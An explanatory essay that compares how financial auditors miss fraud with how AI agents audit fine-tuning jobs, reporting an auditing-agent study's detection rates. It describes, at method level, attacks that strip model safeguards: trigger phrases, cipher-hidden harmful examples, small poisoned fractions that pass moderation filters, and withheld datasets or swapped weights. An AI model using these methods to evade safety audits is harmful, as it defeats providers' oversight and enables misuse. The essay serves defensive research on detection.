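# Why financial auditors miss deliberate misstatement, and what that predicts for AI agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

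## What a financial audit and a fine-tuning audit each examine

In a financial audit, an accounting firm independent of the company examines its financial statements. The company's managers prepare these statements, which consist of a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, and explanatory notes. Investors and lenders have to rely on them without seeing the underlying books. The auditor examines at least some of the books and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company fairly.

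Fine-tuning audits are much newer than financial audits. Companies that own large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may let customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the customers' own data. A few customers may want a model that will help with crimes, so researchers have begun to build AI agents that inspect a training job and report how dangerous the resulting model is.

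Financial auditors and fine-tuning auditors both examine material that another party has supplied and may have falsified. Researchers have studied for decades how financial auditors perform when managers lie to them. Nobody has a comparable record for fine-tuning audits, so the research on financial audits may show how they could fail, provided the two jobs are alike in the relevant ways.

### Misstatement, error and fraud

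Auditors in many countries follow a common set of international standards, which national bodies reissue with small changes. One of these reissues, *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025) from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), defines a misstatement as any difference between what a company reports and what the accounting rules require, including omissions. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements. Auditors have no duty to find misstatements that are not material.

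Intention separates fraud from error. A clerk who accidentally enters a sale twice has made an error, but a sales director who invents a sale has committed fraud, even if the revenue figure is wrong by the same amount. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national issue of the new international standard on fraud, applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 and defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Under the standard, even a small fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as material, because it casts doubt on the integrity of the person responsible for the company's controls. An auditor who suspects fraud must act on the suspicion but leaves the legal finding to others.

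Auditors are concerned with two kinds of fraud. In fraudulent financial reporting, managers falsify the financial statements, for instance by making fictitious entries, recording an expense late, or improperly changing the assumptions behind an estimate. They may want to meet the market's expectations, secure a bank loan, or collect a bonus. Misappropriation of assets is theft, such as when an employee keeps customers' payments or has the company pay a supplier that does not exist. Employees often steal amounts too small to be material, but managers also steal and are better able to hide it.

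Fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by employees because, according to the Malaysian standard, managers can override the controls they run and alter the records that the auditor will read. Controls are the procedures that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. Fraudulent reporting is a closer parallel than theft to a hostile fine-tuning job because in both cases the deceiver supplies the evidence.

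### The steps of a financial audit

An accounting firm investigates a company before accepting it as a client. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* (2011), an American introduction for non-auditors, firms typically run background checks on certain senior managers and on members of the audit committee, the group of directors that hires and oversees the auditor. A firm that is replacing another asks its predecessor about management's integrity and about any disagreements. The new firm also checks whether its own staff know the industry and whether any of them have investments or relationships that would compromise their independence. It reconsiders every year whether to keep the client. Managers must acknowledge that they are responsible for the financial statements and for giving the auditor access to all relevant information.

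Next the auditor works out where the statements are most likely to be wrong. The team studies the business and its industry, compares this year's figures with last year's and with those of similar companies, and asks managers and the audit committee what they know about any fraud. The team also discusses how managers could falsify the accounts and conceal it. The international standard requires the auditor to start by presuming that revenue is at risk of fraud, and to treat management override of controls as a risk in every company.

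Auditors have a way of expressing all this as a sum. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the statements are materially misstated, and textbooks usually write it as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone applies a control. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or testing better. If an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, the auditor must reduce detection risk to 10%. These figures are less exact than they look, and the AUASB treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Detection risk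 still carries over directly to fine-tuning audits. An agent that flagged 70 of every 100 harmful jobs would have a detection risk of 30%.

The auditor then tests whether the controls work as described and examines a portion of the transactions, since examining all of them would take too long and cost too much. Some tests are designed to detect manipulation by managers. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants requires auditors to test journal entries (the individual postings that make up the ledger), including entries from the end of the period, to review how earlier estimates turned out, and to check whether unusual transactions had a business purpose. Auditors must also vary their procedures so that the company cannot fully predict them.

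An auditor must exercise professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards the evidence, throughout the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies in the US. Its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

Near the end of the audit, the auditor obtains written representations from management, usually in a signed letter. Under New Zealand's version of the standard, the External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), the signatories confirm that they have met their responsibility for the financial statements, that they have given the auditor all the agreed information, and that the statements reflect every transaction. The fraud standard adds a confirmation that they have disclosed any fraud they know of or suspect. The auditor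 must obtain the letter but always needs other evidence as well. If the signatories refuse to give the core confirmations, or the auditor doubts their integrity so much that the letter is unreliable, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

The audit ends with that opinion. A clean, or "unqualified", opinion means that the auditor has gathered enough evidence to conclude that the statements as a whole are fair in all material respects. An auditor who can't reach that conclusion issues a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion, or a disclaimer of opinion. Even a clean opinion offers only reasonable assurance, which the standards describe as a high but not absolute level of confidence.

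### What fine-tuning is, and why a provider would check it

A language model produces text by performing a calculation on its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model behaves, including whether it refuses a dangerous request. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training.

A fine-tuning job is one request from a developer, who supplies the data, to a provider, which owns the original model and runs the training. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps. The developer writes a dataset of example prompts with the desired answers, uploads it, starts a job on a chosen model and evaluates the result. The dataset can be small. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Most developers want something routine, such as consistent formatting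 or better document classification.

The provider worries that the same adjustment can undo safety training. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, described an early demonstration on two models in a January 2024 policy brief. Training on ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and it cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models would then help with harmful tasks that were not in the examples. Training on data with no explicitly harmful content could also weaken the safeguards.

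*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that ordinary training on innocent data can also weaken a model's refusals, so the damage need not be deliberate. Fine-tuning therefore has its own version of error and fraud, in which a careless developer and a malicious one may produce models with similar faults.

Providers have run automatic checks for some time. Microsoft has screened the training data, failing the job if harmful content exceeded a set severity, and has tested the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. These checks are cheap to run and catch crude cases. They are less likely to catch a dataset in which every example looks innocent, or a model that misbehaves only when prompted in a particular way. To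 find those, an inspector has to read the data, form a suspicion and test it on the model.

### The steps of a fine-tuning audit

Egler and colleagues gave that job to an auditing agent, a language model with tools for inspecting the dataset and sending prompts to other models. The agent can use the tools in any order and any number of times, but the logic of an audit is roughly as follows.

The auditing agent reads examples from the dataset and looks for patterns that might change the model's behaviour in a worrying way. It then gives the same prompts to the original and fine-tuned models and compares their answers, because Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless and want to find only what the fine-tuning introduced. If the original model refuses a request and the fine-tuned model complies, the fine-tuning probably caused the change. The agent is also instructed to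 consider whether a harmful answer is specific enough to be of real use, whether the model gives harmful answers to innocent requests, and whether the problem stays within one subject or spreads to others.

At the end, the agent assigns a risk score from 0 to 10 and presents its evidence. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved properly in every test, 5 or 6 means it gave worrying answers in particular contexts, and 9 or 10 means it had severe and systematic safety failures. The provider picks a threshold, and the system flags every job that scores at or above it.

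A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more harmless ones, each of which may belong to a paying customer with a legitimate product. Financial auditing doesn't officially make this tradeoff. The AUASB's definition of audit risk excludes the risk of wrongly concluding that sound accounts are misstated, because the AUASB considers that risk ordinarily insignificant.

Unlike a financial auditor, the agent does not check the developer's background, question the developer or collect signed assurances. But it can query the fine-tuned model directly, thousands of times if the budget allows, and a financial auditor has no equivalent way to test a balance sheet.

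### Hosted jobs and submitted models

How much an auditor can take for granted depends on who ran the training. In a hosted job, the provider trains the model on its own computers, so it knows that the dataset it has is the complete file used in training. It also owns the original model and knows that the new model came from that model and that file. The purpose of the examples remains uncertain, as does the model's response to prompts that the auditor has not thought of. Egler and colleagues studied only hosted jobs.

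A submitted model is one that the developer trained elsewhere and then handed over for inspection. The auditor can run the weights to verify how they respond to the prompts it tries, but it has to take the developer's word for how they were trained. The dataset provided may leave out the most harmful examples, or may be a different dataset altogether. The developer may have started from a different model than the one it named, which would invalidate the comparison between the model before and after fine-tuning. The developer may also later deploy different weights from the ones the auditor saw.

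Financial auditors nearly always work under conditions like these. The AUASB concedes that an auditor can never be certain of having complete information, has no legal power of search and is not an expert in authenticating documents. It allows auditors to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. Auditors obtain a representation letter partly to address these limits. The External Reporting Board reasons that an auditor cannot conclude that managers have handed over everything without at least asking them. Lessons from accounting about withheld or forged evidence should therefore apply much more strongly to submitted models than to hosted jobs.

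The balance between the two settings may also be shifting towards submitted models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026 and narrowed access again on 2 July. According to a company notice that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the last day active customers can start a training job is 6 January 2027. Developers who lose a hosted service can still fine-tune models whose weights are free to download, and anyone who audits the result will be examining a submitted model.

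### Counterparts

| Financial audit | Fine-tuning audit | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Developer | Good. Each supplies the material under examination and may wish to deceive. |
| Fraud and error | Deliberate and accidental loss of safeguards | Fair. The risk score measures harm and leaves intent open. |
| Last year's accounts | Model before training | Fair for a hosted job, where the provider owns the original. Weaker for a submitted model. |
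| Ledger | Dataset | Bad for a hosted job. A ledger describes events elsewhere and can be false; the dataset is the actual cause of the change in the model. Better for a submitted model, where the developer can hand over a false dataset. |
| Financial statements | Fine-tuned model | Bad. Statements make claims that an auditor can compare with records. A model makes no claims about itself, so the auditor has to draw its behaviour out. |
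| Management representation | None | No counterpart in the published agent's procedure. |
| Opinion | Risk score | Bad. An opinion is a public judgement in one of a few set forms. A score is a number for the provider, which becomes a verdict only at a threshold of the provider's choosing. |

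## How corporate fraud comes to light, and how little of it auditors find

Suppose 100 companies falsify their accounts. Thirty of the frauds eventually come to light, and auditors are the first to expose three of them. The auditors' share of discoveries is 10% (three of 30), but their detection rate is only 3% (three of 100).

Researchers can use a collection of known frauds to measure what share of them auditors discovered. To calculate a detection rate, they also need to estimate how many frauds nobody found. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made such an estimate possible for large US companies.

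### What fraud examiners report

The best-known figures on who finds fraud come from a professional body, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys examiners every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

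Tips first exposed 43% of these frauds. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, found 15%, and managers found 13% through reviews. External auditors found 2%, fewer than came to light by accident, although 83% of the victims had an outside firm audit their financial statements. The frauds that external auditors found had run for a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by a tip.

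The 2% figure is weak evidence about material misstatement. About 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of assets, and 45% involved corruption, such as bribes and kickbacks. Only 6% involved false financial statements, and nearly all of those also involved one of the other two. Most of the thefts were also small relative to the victim's size. At organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, the median loss was $145,000, or less than 0.015% of revenue, which is rarely material.

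The survey also covers only frauds that people commit against their own employer. A chief executive who inflates profits to support the share price is deceiving investors, so that fraud does not fit the definition well. The respondents see some discoveries more than others, because 59% were in-house examiners and only 2% gave external auditing as their main occupation.

In the survey, false statements ran for a median of 24 months before anyone detected them, twice the median for all cases. A scheme of that length normally spans two year-ends, so at an audited company it will usually have gone undetected through at least one annual audit. False statements were also the most expensive category, at a median of $1 million, although ACFE measures their cost by the size of the misstatement and not by the money lost.

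### Who exposed fraud at large US companies

Lawsuits are a better source on managers who mislead investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together, from 1996 to 2004. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so the sample is unlikely to miss an important fraud. A bigger problem is that many of the suits have no merit, so the economists kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After a few further exclusions, they had 216 cases.

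These are alleged frauds. The companies settled before a verdict, partly because insurance for directors does not pay out if a court finds them guilty. Some of the cases may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who started the exposure. They applied this rule strictly, so for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against the company were unusually high before the news broke. To check the dates, they looked at share prices, which fell an average of 20% in the two days around each exposure.

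In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
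| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

These counts are from the October 2009 manuscript of the article, which the *Journal of Finance* published a year later. Auditors found 10.5% of the 152 cases, or 7.4% of all 216. Weighting the 152 cases by the fines and settlements that followed also lowers the auditors' share to about 7%, so they did somewhat worse on the bigger frauds.

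Dyck and colleagues emphasise the effort it takes to get information when explaining why journalists and short sellers do better at finding fraud than people with access to the books. Employees come across fraud while doing their jobs, and an industry regulator may find it while inspecting something else. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft of their paper, compares an official investigator's task to looking for a needle in a haystack.

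That explanation works well for the SEC but less well for auditors. In the study's statistical model, a potential whistleblower without inside access was 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. Auditors and employees were the only groups that relied mostly on inside information, yet auditors still ranked sixth. Access evidently helps, but an auditor must also recognise what the evidence means and be willing to act on it. Auditors have little incentive to act, because they gain little by exposing a client.

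Financial rewards seem to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under US law, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. Without a reward, an employee has good reason to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities.

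Auditors' share of discoveries rose from 7 of 114 cases (6%) before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 to 9 of 38 (24%) after it. The act restricted the consulting work that audit firms could do, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and increased the scrutiny of companies' internal controls. A new auditing standard on fraud followed within months, and the Enron scandal had already frightened the profession. Dyck and colleagues cannot separate these causes, and nine cases are too few to establish a lasting change. Still, the increase suggests that rules and incentives partly explain why auditors found so few frauds before 2002.

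### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

All these figures describe known frauds. Getting from them to the total takes one step of probability theory. The chance that a company commits fraud and is caught equals the chance that it commits fraud multiplied by the chance that a fraud gets caught. Rearranged, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught | fraud)

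A list of exposed frauds is enough to estimate the numerator of the detection rate, but the denominator is harder to estimate because it also includes frauds that were never exposed.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how common corporate fraud is from a natural experiment, an event that happens to treat two similar groups differently. In 2001, Arthur Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large US public companies. The Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, so all its clients had to find another auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for problems they might otherwise inherit, and journalists and short sellers were looking for another fraud like Enron's. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so managers could not have adjusted their earlier frauds to prepare for the extra scrutiny.

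The researchers set a cut-off date of 30 November 2001. They counted the frauds that began before then and came to light between then and the end of 2003, in two groups: 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. Writing the formula once for each group and dividing gives

Pr(fraud and caught | others) / Pr(fraud and caught | Andersen) = [Pr(fraud | others) × Pr(caught | fraud, others)] / [Pr(fraud | Andersen) × Pr(caught | fraud, Andersen)]

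Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. If Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the two Pr(fraud) terms cancel. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, the last term equals 1. The chance that a fraud comes to light at a company under ordinary scrutiny then equals a ratio of two things that researchers can count.

For example, auditors detected only 21 of the frauds, and the published ratio implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies. Those are rates of 1.98% (7 of 353) for former Andersen clients and 0.58% (14 of 2,404) for the others. The second rate is 0.29 times the first.

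Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds that auditors detected | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder class actions for fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They pool the first two measures because a new auditor is most likely to find problems in the accounts themselves. That reasoning seems right, but 168 of the 189 pooled cases are restatements, and a company can restate its accounts without having committed fraud. The popular summary that "two-thirds of frauds go undetected" therefore depends largely on evidence about misstatements in general.

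In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing that by the 0.33 chance of detection suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Using the class-action ratio of 0.47 instead would give 7%. Other methods mostly produce similar or higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a model of newly listed companies that implies 10% to 15%, and a survey in which finance chiefs estimated that 18% of companies misrepresent their performance.

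The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients is almost certainly false. By one estimate, in about a quarter of cases the same Andersen partner took the client along to a new firm, and that partner may not have been eager to find old mistakes. Any frauds missed this way make the 0.33 estimate too high. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at these companies, the true chance of detection elsewhere would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The general suspicion of all companies after Enron also inflates the estimate, since it probably raised detection in the comparison group above its normal level.

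The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies is more worrying, because if it is wrong, the error could run the other way. If they had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the true chance of detection would be about 0.50. Andersen's reputation makes this an obvious suspicion, so Dyck and colleagues tested it with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, before the scandal. After allowing for size, debt, profitability and industry, they found that Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, the gap should have persisted. For restatements it disappeared, with a ratio of 1.12 across 450 cases. For class actions the ratio was 0.63, not significantly different from 1, but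 with 53 cases the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The assumption therefore looks sound for restatements but less certain for fraud proper.

The 0.29 figure means that under ordinary conditions, auditors exposed frauds at 29% of the rate they managed among former Andersen clients, where everybody expected trouble. If that is right, auditors can find many of the frauds they normally miss. But the evidence is thin, since moving a single case from the Andersen group to the other group would raise the ratio from 0.29 to 0.37.

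### A rough detection rate for auditors

The one-third estimate covers discovery by anyone, including journalists and disgruntled employees. Multiplying it by the auditors' share of discoveries gives a rough detection rate for auditors alone:

0.105 × 0.33 ≈ 0.035

On this calculation, auditors publicly expose about 3.5% of frauds at large companies. The estimate is about 2.5% if we use their 7.4% share of all 216 cases, and about 8% if we use their 24% share after Sarbanes-Oxley.

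The two inputs are not strictly compatible, because the one-third figure comes mostly from restatements and the shares come from class actions. About 35% of the frauds in the class-action sample consist of hiding some other illegal conduct from investors. Sotheby's, for example, failed to disclose that it was fixing prices with its rival auction house, Christie's. An auditor has little chance of noticing such conduct in the accounts, so auditors' share of purely accounting frauds must be higher than 10.5%.

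The estimate also depends heavily on the rule for crediting auditors. The Andersen study counts a fraud as detected by an auditor even if the company or an analyst broke the news, provided that the auditor had issued a qualified opinion plausibly related to it. Under this looser rule, Dyck and colleagues list 44 frauds detected by auditors, compared with 16 under their stricter rule in the same collection of class actions. Forty-four out of 216 is 20%, and a third of that is about 7%. The calculation puts auditors' rate of public detection in single figures, but it is too rough to narrow the range much further.

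### Misstatements corrected before publication

All of these studies miss frauds that auditors catch before the financial statements are published, so they undercount auditors' successes. Suppose a sales director invents a large order in December. In February the auditor asks for proof of delivery, gets none, and insists that the company remove the sale. The statements published in March are then correct, no investor loses money, no one sues, and the fraud appears in none of the data. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out frauds caught too early to become public.

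The objection is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on how often such corrections happen. Suppose auditors expose 3.5 of every 100 frauds that reach publication. To catch 20% of all attempted frauds, they would also have to stop about 21 before publication for every 100 that got through. To catch 50%, they would have to stop 93.

Public records don't show how many of the corrections that auditors propose involve fraud. Auditors note these corrections in their working papers, which accounting firms and their clients normally keep confidential. Even a complete set of working papers would leave the number in doubt, because a manager whose invented sale is discovered will usually call it a mistake, and an auditor who has obtained the correction may have little reason to argue.

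Audits may also prevent fraud by discouraging managers from trying it, so they could do a lot of good even if auditors publicly expose only a small share of frauds. In the ACFE survey, victims with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and their frauds lasted a median of 12 months instead of 15. Organisations that pay for audits tend to have other controls too, so the comparison can't show that the audits were responsible.

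Fine-tuning audits have the opposite gap in their records. The provider audits a job before anyone can use the model, so its logs would include every harmful job that the auditing agent stopped, but would not show which of the jobs it passed were harmful. A provider that had blocked thousands of jobs could therefore still not know whether its detection rate was 90% or 10%.

A provider could adapt the Andersen method to estimate what share of harmful jobs its ordinary audits catch. It could select some incoming jobs at random and audit them far more intensively than usual, with a larger budget and human experts. It would then divide the rate of confirmed harmful jobs under ordinary audits by the rate under intensive ones. The weakest point of the Andersen study is its assumption that the two groups it compares are equally honest, and random selection would remove the need for that assumption.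 Intensive audits would still miss some harmful jobs, so the result, like the Andersen study's 0.33, would be an upper limit on the detection rate.

### Who could expose a harmful fine-tuning job

When financial auditors miss a fraud, an employee, a supplier or a short seller may still expose it, sometimes years later. In the ACFE survey, employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Companies need all three groups to operate, and a large fraud is hard to hide from all of them.

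A malicious developer may work alone, since one person can write or download a small dataset, submit it and use the finished model. In that case there are no colleagues who might become uneasy, no suppliers whose invoices might not match, no shareholders who might sue and no traded shares for a short seller to bet against.

The prospects are better when the developer is a company. Its engineers may know what the model is for, and so may contractors who wrote the training examples. A provider could give them a confidential way to report concerns and perhaps pay for information that proves correct. The healthcare cases suggest that rewards can bring employees forward, though the rewards would have to be large enough to outweigh the risk of losing a job. If the developer offers the model to the public, its users can also report problems, as customers do with corporate fraud. They are likely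 to report a model that insults them or gives dangerous advice unprompted, but much less likely to report one that helps them do something illegal, since that may be why they chose it.

If the finished model stays on the provider's computers, the most promising substitute for a tipster is probably the provider itself, which can monitor the requests people send and the answers they receive. This makes the provider more like an industry regulator, who sees a company's conduct in the course of other work, than an auditor who visits once a year. The purpose of a model that looked harmless during the audit may become clear when somebody starts using it. But the provider would need to look at this traffic, and a patient developer might use the model rarely.

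A submitted model that runs on the developer's own computers offers no such view. If the developer publishes the weights, independent researchers can test them and report what they find, much as analysts study published accounts. If the developer keeps the weights private, only the victims and the police are left to notice a problem. In the ACFE survey, 2% of frauds were detected through police notification, after a median of 24 months, the longest of any detection method. With the same delay, a model would have been in use for two years before it was detected.

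## A fine-tuning auditing agent and its measured detection rate

Researchers who plant the harmful cases themselves know how many there are, so they can measure a detection rate. Egler and colleagues did this for fine-tuning in October 2025. They ran eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, and had an auditing agent inspect each job many times. With a full set of tools, the agent flagged the harmful jobs in 56.2% of inspections and the harmless ones in 1%.

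### The agent's tools

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, with no extra training in auditing. Its instructions named no particular attack, because Egler and colleagues wanted them to work against new attacks too. It had up to six tools:

- A dataset viewer returns one training example per request.
- A summariser covers the whole dataset. It splits the data into chunks of 100 examples, and a smaller model copies out anything suspicious from each chunk. A second pass condenses the results into a short report.
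- A query tool sends the same prompt to the original model and the fine-tuned model and returns both answers.
- A benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and physical harm, measures how often a model gives a harmful answer.
- An adapted version of the benchmark lets the agent alter every request to test a suspicion, for instance by adding a phrase that recurs in the training data. It can also decode the answers before grading.
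- A Python tool runs code that the agent writes, mostly to encode and decode messages.

The adapted benchmark is necessary because many harmful models look safe under ordinary tests. In one published audit, the agent noticed that about half of the 12,000 training examples contained the same marker. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 6% of the benchmark's ordinary requests, which is close to normal. When the agent put the marker in front of each request, the rate rose to 40%.

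An average audit with only the dataset viewer and the query tool took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. Training the average job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost. The benchmarks and the summariser make an audit longer and more expensive.

### The thirteen jobs

The eight harmful jobs reproduced attacks from earlier research:

- Two taught the model to drop its refusals when it received a particular instruction.
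- Two hid harmful examples in code, one using a letter-substitution cipher and the other a scheme that reads like poetry.
- One trained the model to write insecure software, which can make a model harmful on other subjects as well.
- One did the same, but tied the insecure software to a trigger phrase.
- One used number sequences generated by a harmful model, which can pass on that model's traits even though the numbers look meaningless.
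- One mixed 1% harmful examples into an ordinary dataset.

Egler and colleagues prompted each finished model as an attacker would and confirmed that the attack worked. They also ran the harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. In the dataset with 1% harmful examples, the filter flagged some ordinary examples but none of the harmful ones.

The five harmless jobs were also difficult to classify. Two used general collections of instructions and helpful answers. One taught the model to link protein sequences to diseases, and another used Kashmiri, a language with little text available for training. The fifth trained the model to write insecure software for people who said they needed it for teaching or research. Its dataset closely resembles the one used in one of the attacks, but in earlier work this version did not make a model harmful on other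 subjects.

All 13 jobs ran on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each combination of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times from scratch, which gives 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The detection rate is a share of audits, and the agent could flag a job in one audit and pass it in the next.

### What the agent caught

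Each column below gives the detection rate at a different false positive rate:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, querying, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Reading, querying, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
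| Reading, querying, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Reading, querying, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The last row counts as the full set because the adapted benchmark can also run without changes. Some entries were probably interpolated between two thresholds, since 1.4% of 160 audits is 2.2, which is not a whole number of audits.

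Querying the models was almost useless by itself, because an agent that has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess which prompts make the model behave harmfully. Reading the data was the most useful single tool at every false positive rate. It let the agent spot trigger phrases, work out ciphers from a few examples, and recognise that a repeated instruction was meant to switch off refusals.

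With the full set of tools, the agent flagged every attack at least once at a 1% false positive rate. It did worst on the job with number sequences. When it did flag that job, it was often partly because it had misread the instruction to reply only with numbers as an attempt to switch off refusals. The summariser exposed the job with 1% harmful data. The job with the trigger phrase received some of the highest scores, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Sonnet 4's training data included descriptions of such attacks. If so, the agent may do worse against an attack that nobody has written about.

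A correct diagnosis did not always count as a detection. In one audit of the insecure-software job, the agent reported that the model almost always wrote exploitable code where security mattered, and gave the job a score of 8. Detection at a 1% false positive rate required a score of 9, so the audit counted as a miss at that rate.

The scores also varied between audits of the same job, partly because an agent can fixate on the first few examples it reads. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits and gave the final reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before setting the score. With only the dataset viewer and the query tool, the combined audit detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. At about $1 per audit, the ten would cost about $10. If the reviewing agent costs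 no more than an ordinary audit, the total is still less than a tenth of the price of an average job.

### Why more tools raised false alarms

Extra tools raised the scores of harmful jobs, but also those of some harmless jobs. Egler and colleagues also report the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job scores higher than one of a harmless job, where random guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.849 for reading examples alone and 0.811 for the full set of tools. The best combination was reading, querying and the adapted benchmark, at 0.865.

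The main reason is that a better-equipped agent is more likely to find the small weaknesses that even innocent fine-tuning causes. In one audit of a harmless job, the agent used a simple letter code to ask for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned model gave a list. In another, the model trained on proteins analysed a sequence's potential as a weapon, which the original model had declined to do. The Kashmiri model tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, though its answers were mostly gibberish.

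Arguably, not all of these were mistakes by the agent. Egler and colleagues labelled the jobs by the kind of dataset, but they asked the agent to score how dangerous the finished model was. A financial auditor who finds a large but honest bookkeeping error has done the job properly, but the equivalent finding would count as a false alarm in this experiment if the score was high enough. A provider could reasonably treat some of these false positives as successes if it wants to block every weakened model, but not if it wants to identify malicious customers.

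The published reports show that choosing a threshold is hard. The protein job, the educational software job and the harmful job with number sequences each received a 6 in one audit, so no threshold could separate them on those scores.

In *AuditBench* (2026), a later test on 56 models with hidden behaviours, agents tended to underuse the tools they were given.

### How firm the 56.2% is

At a threshold of 9, the agent with the full set of tools flagged the job in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs and in one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the false alarm but leaves only 10 detections, or 6.2%, because the other 80 had scores of exactly 9, the same as the false alarm. If the agent had given that harmless job an 8, its detection rate with no false positives would have been 56.2%.

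One false alarm in 100 audits is also a poor basis for estimating a false positive rate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so a provider with 10,000 harmless jobs a month could see anywhere from about 3 to 540 false alarms. The reviewing agent raised no false alarms in 100 audits, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

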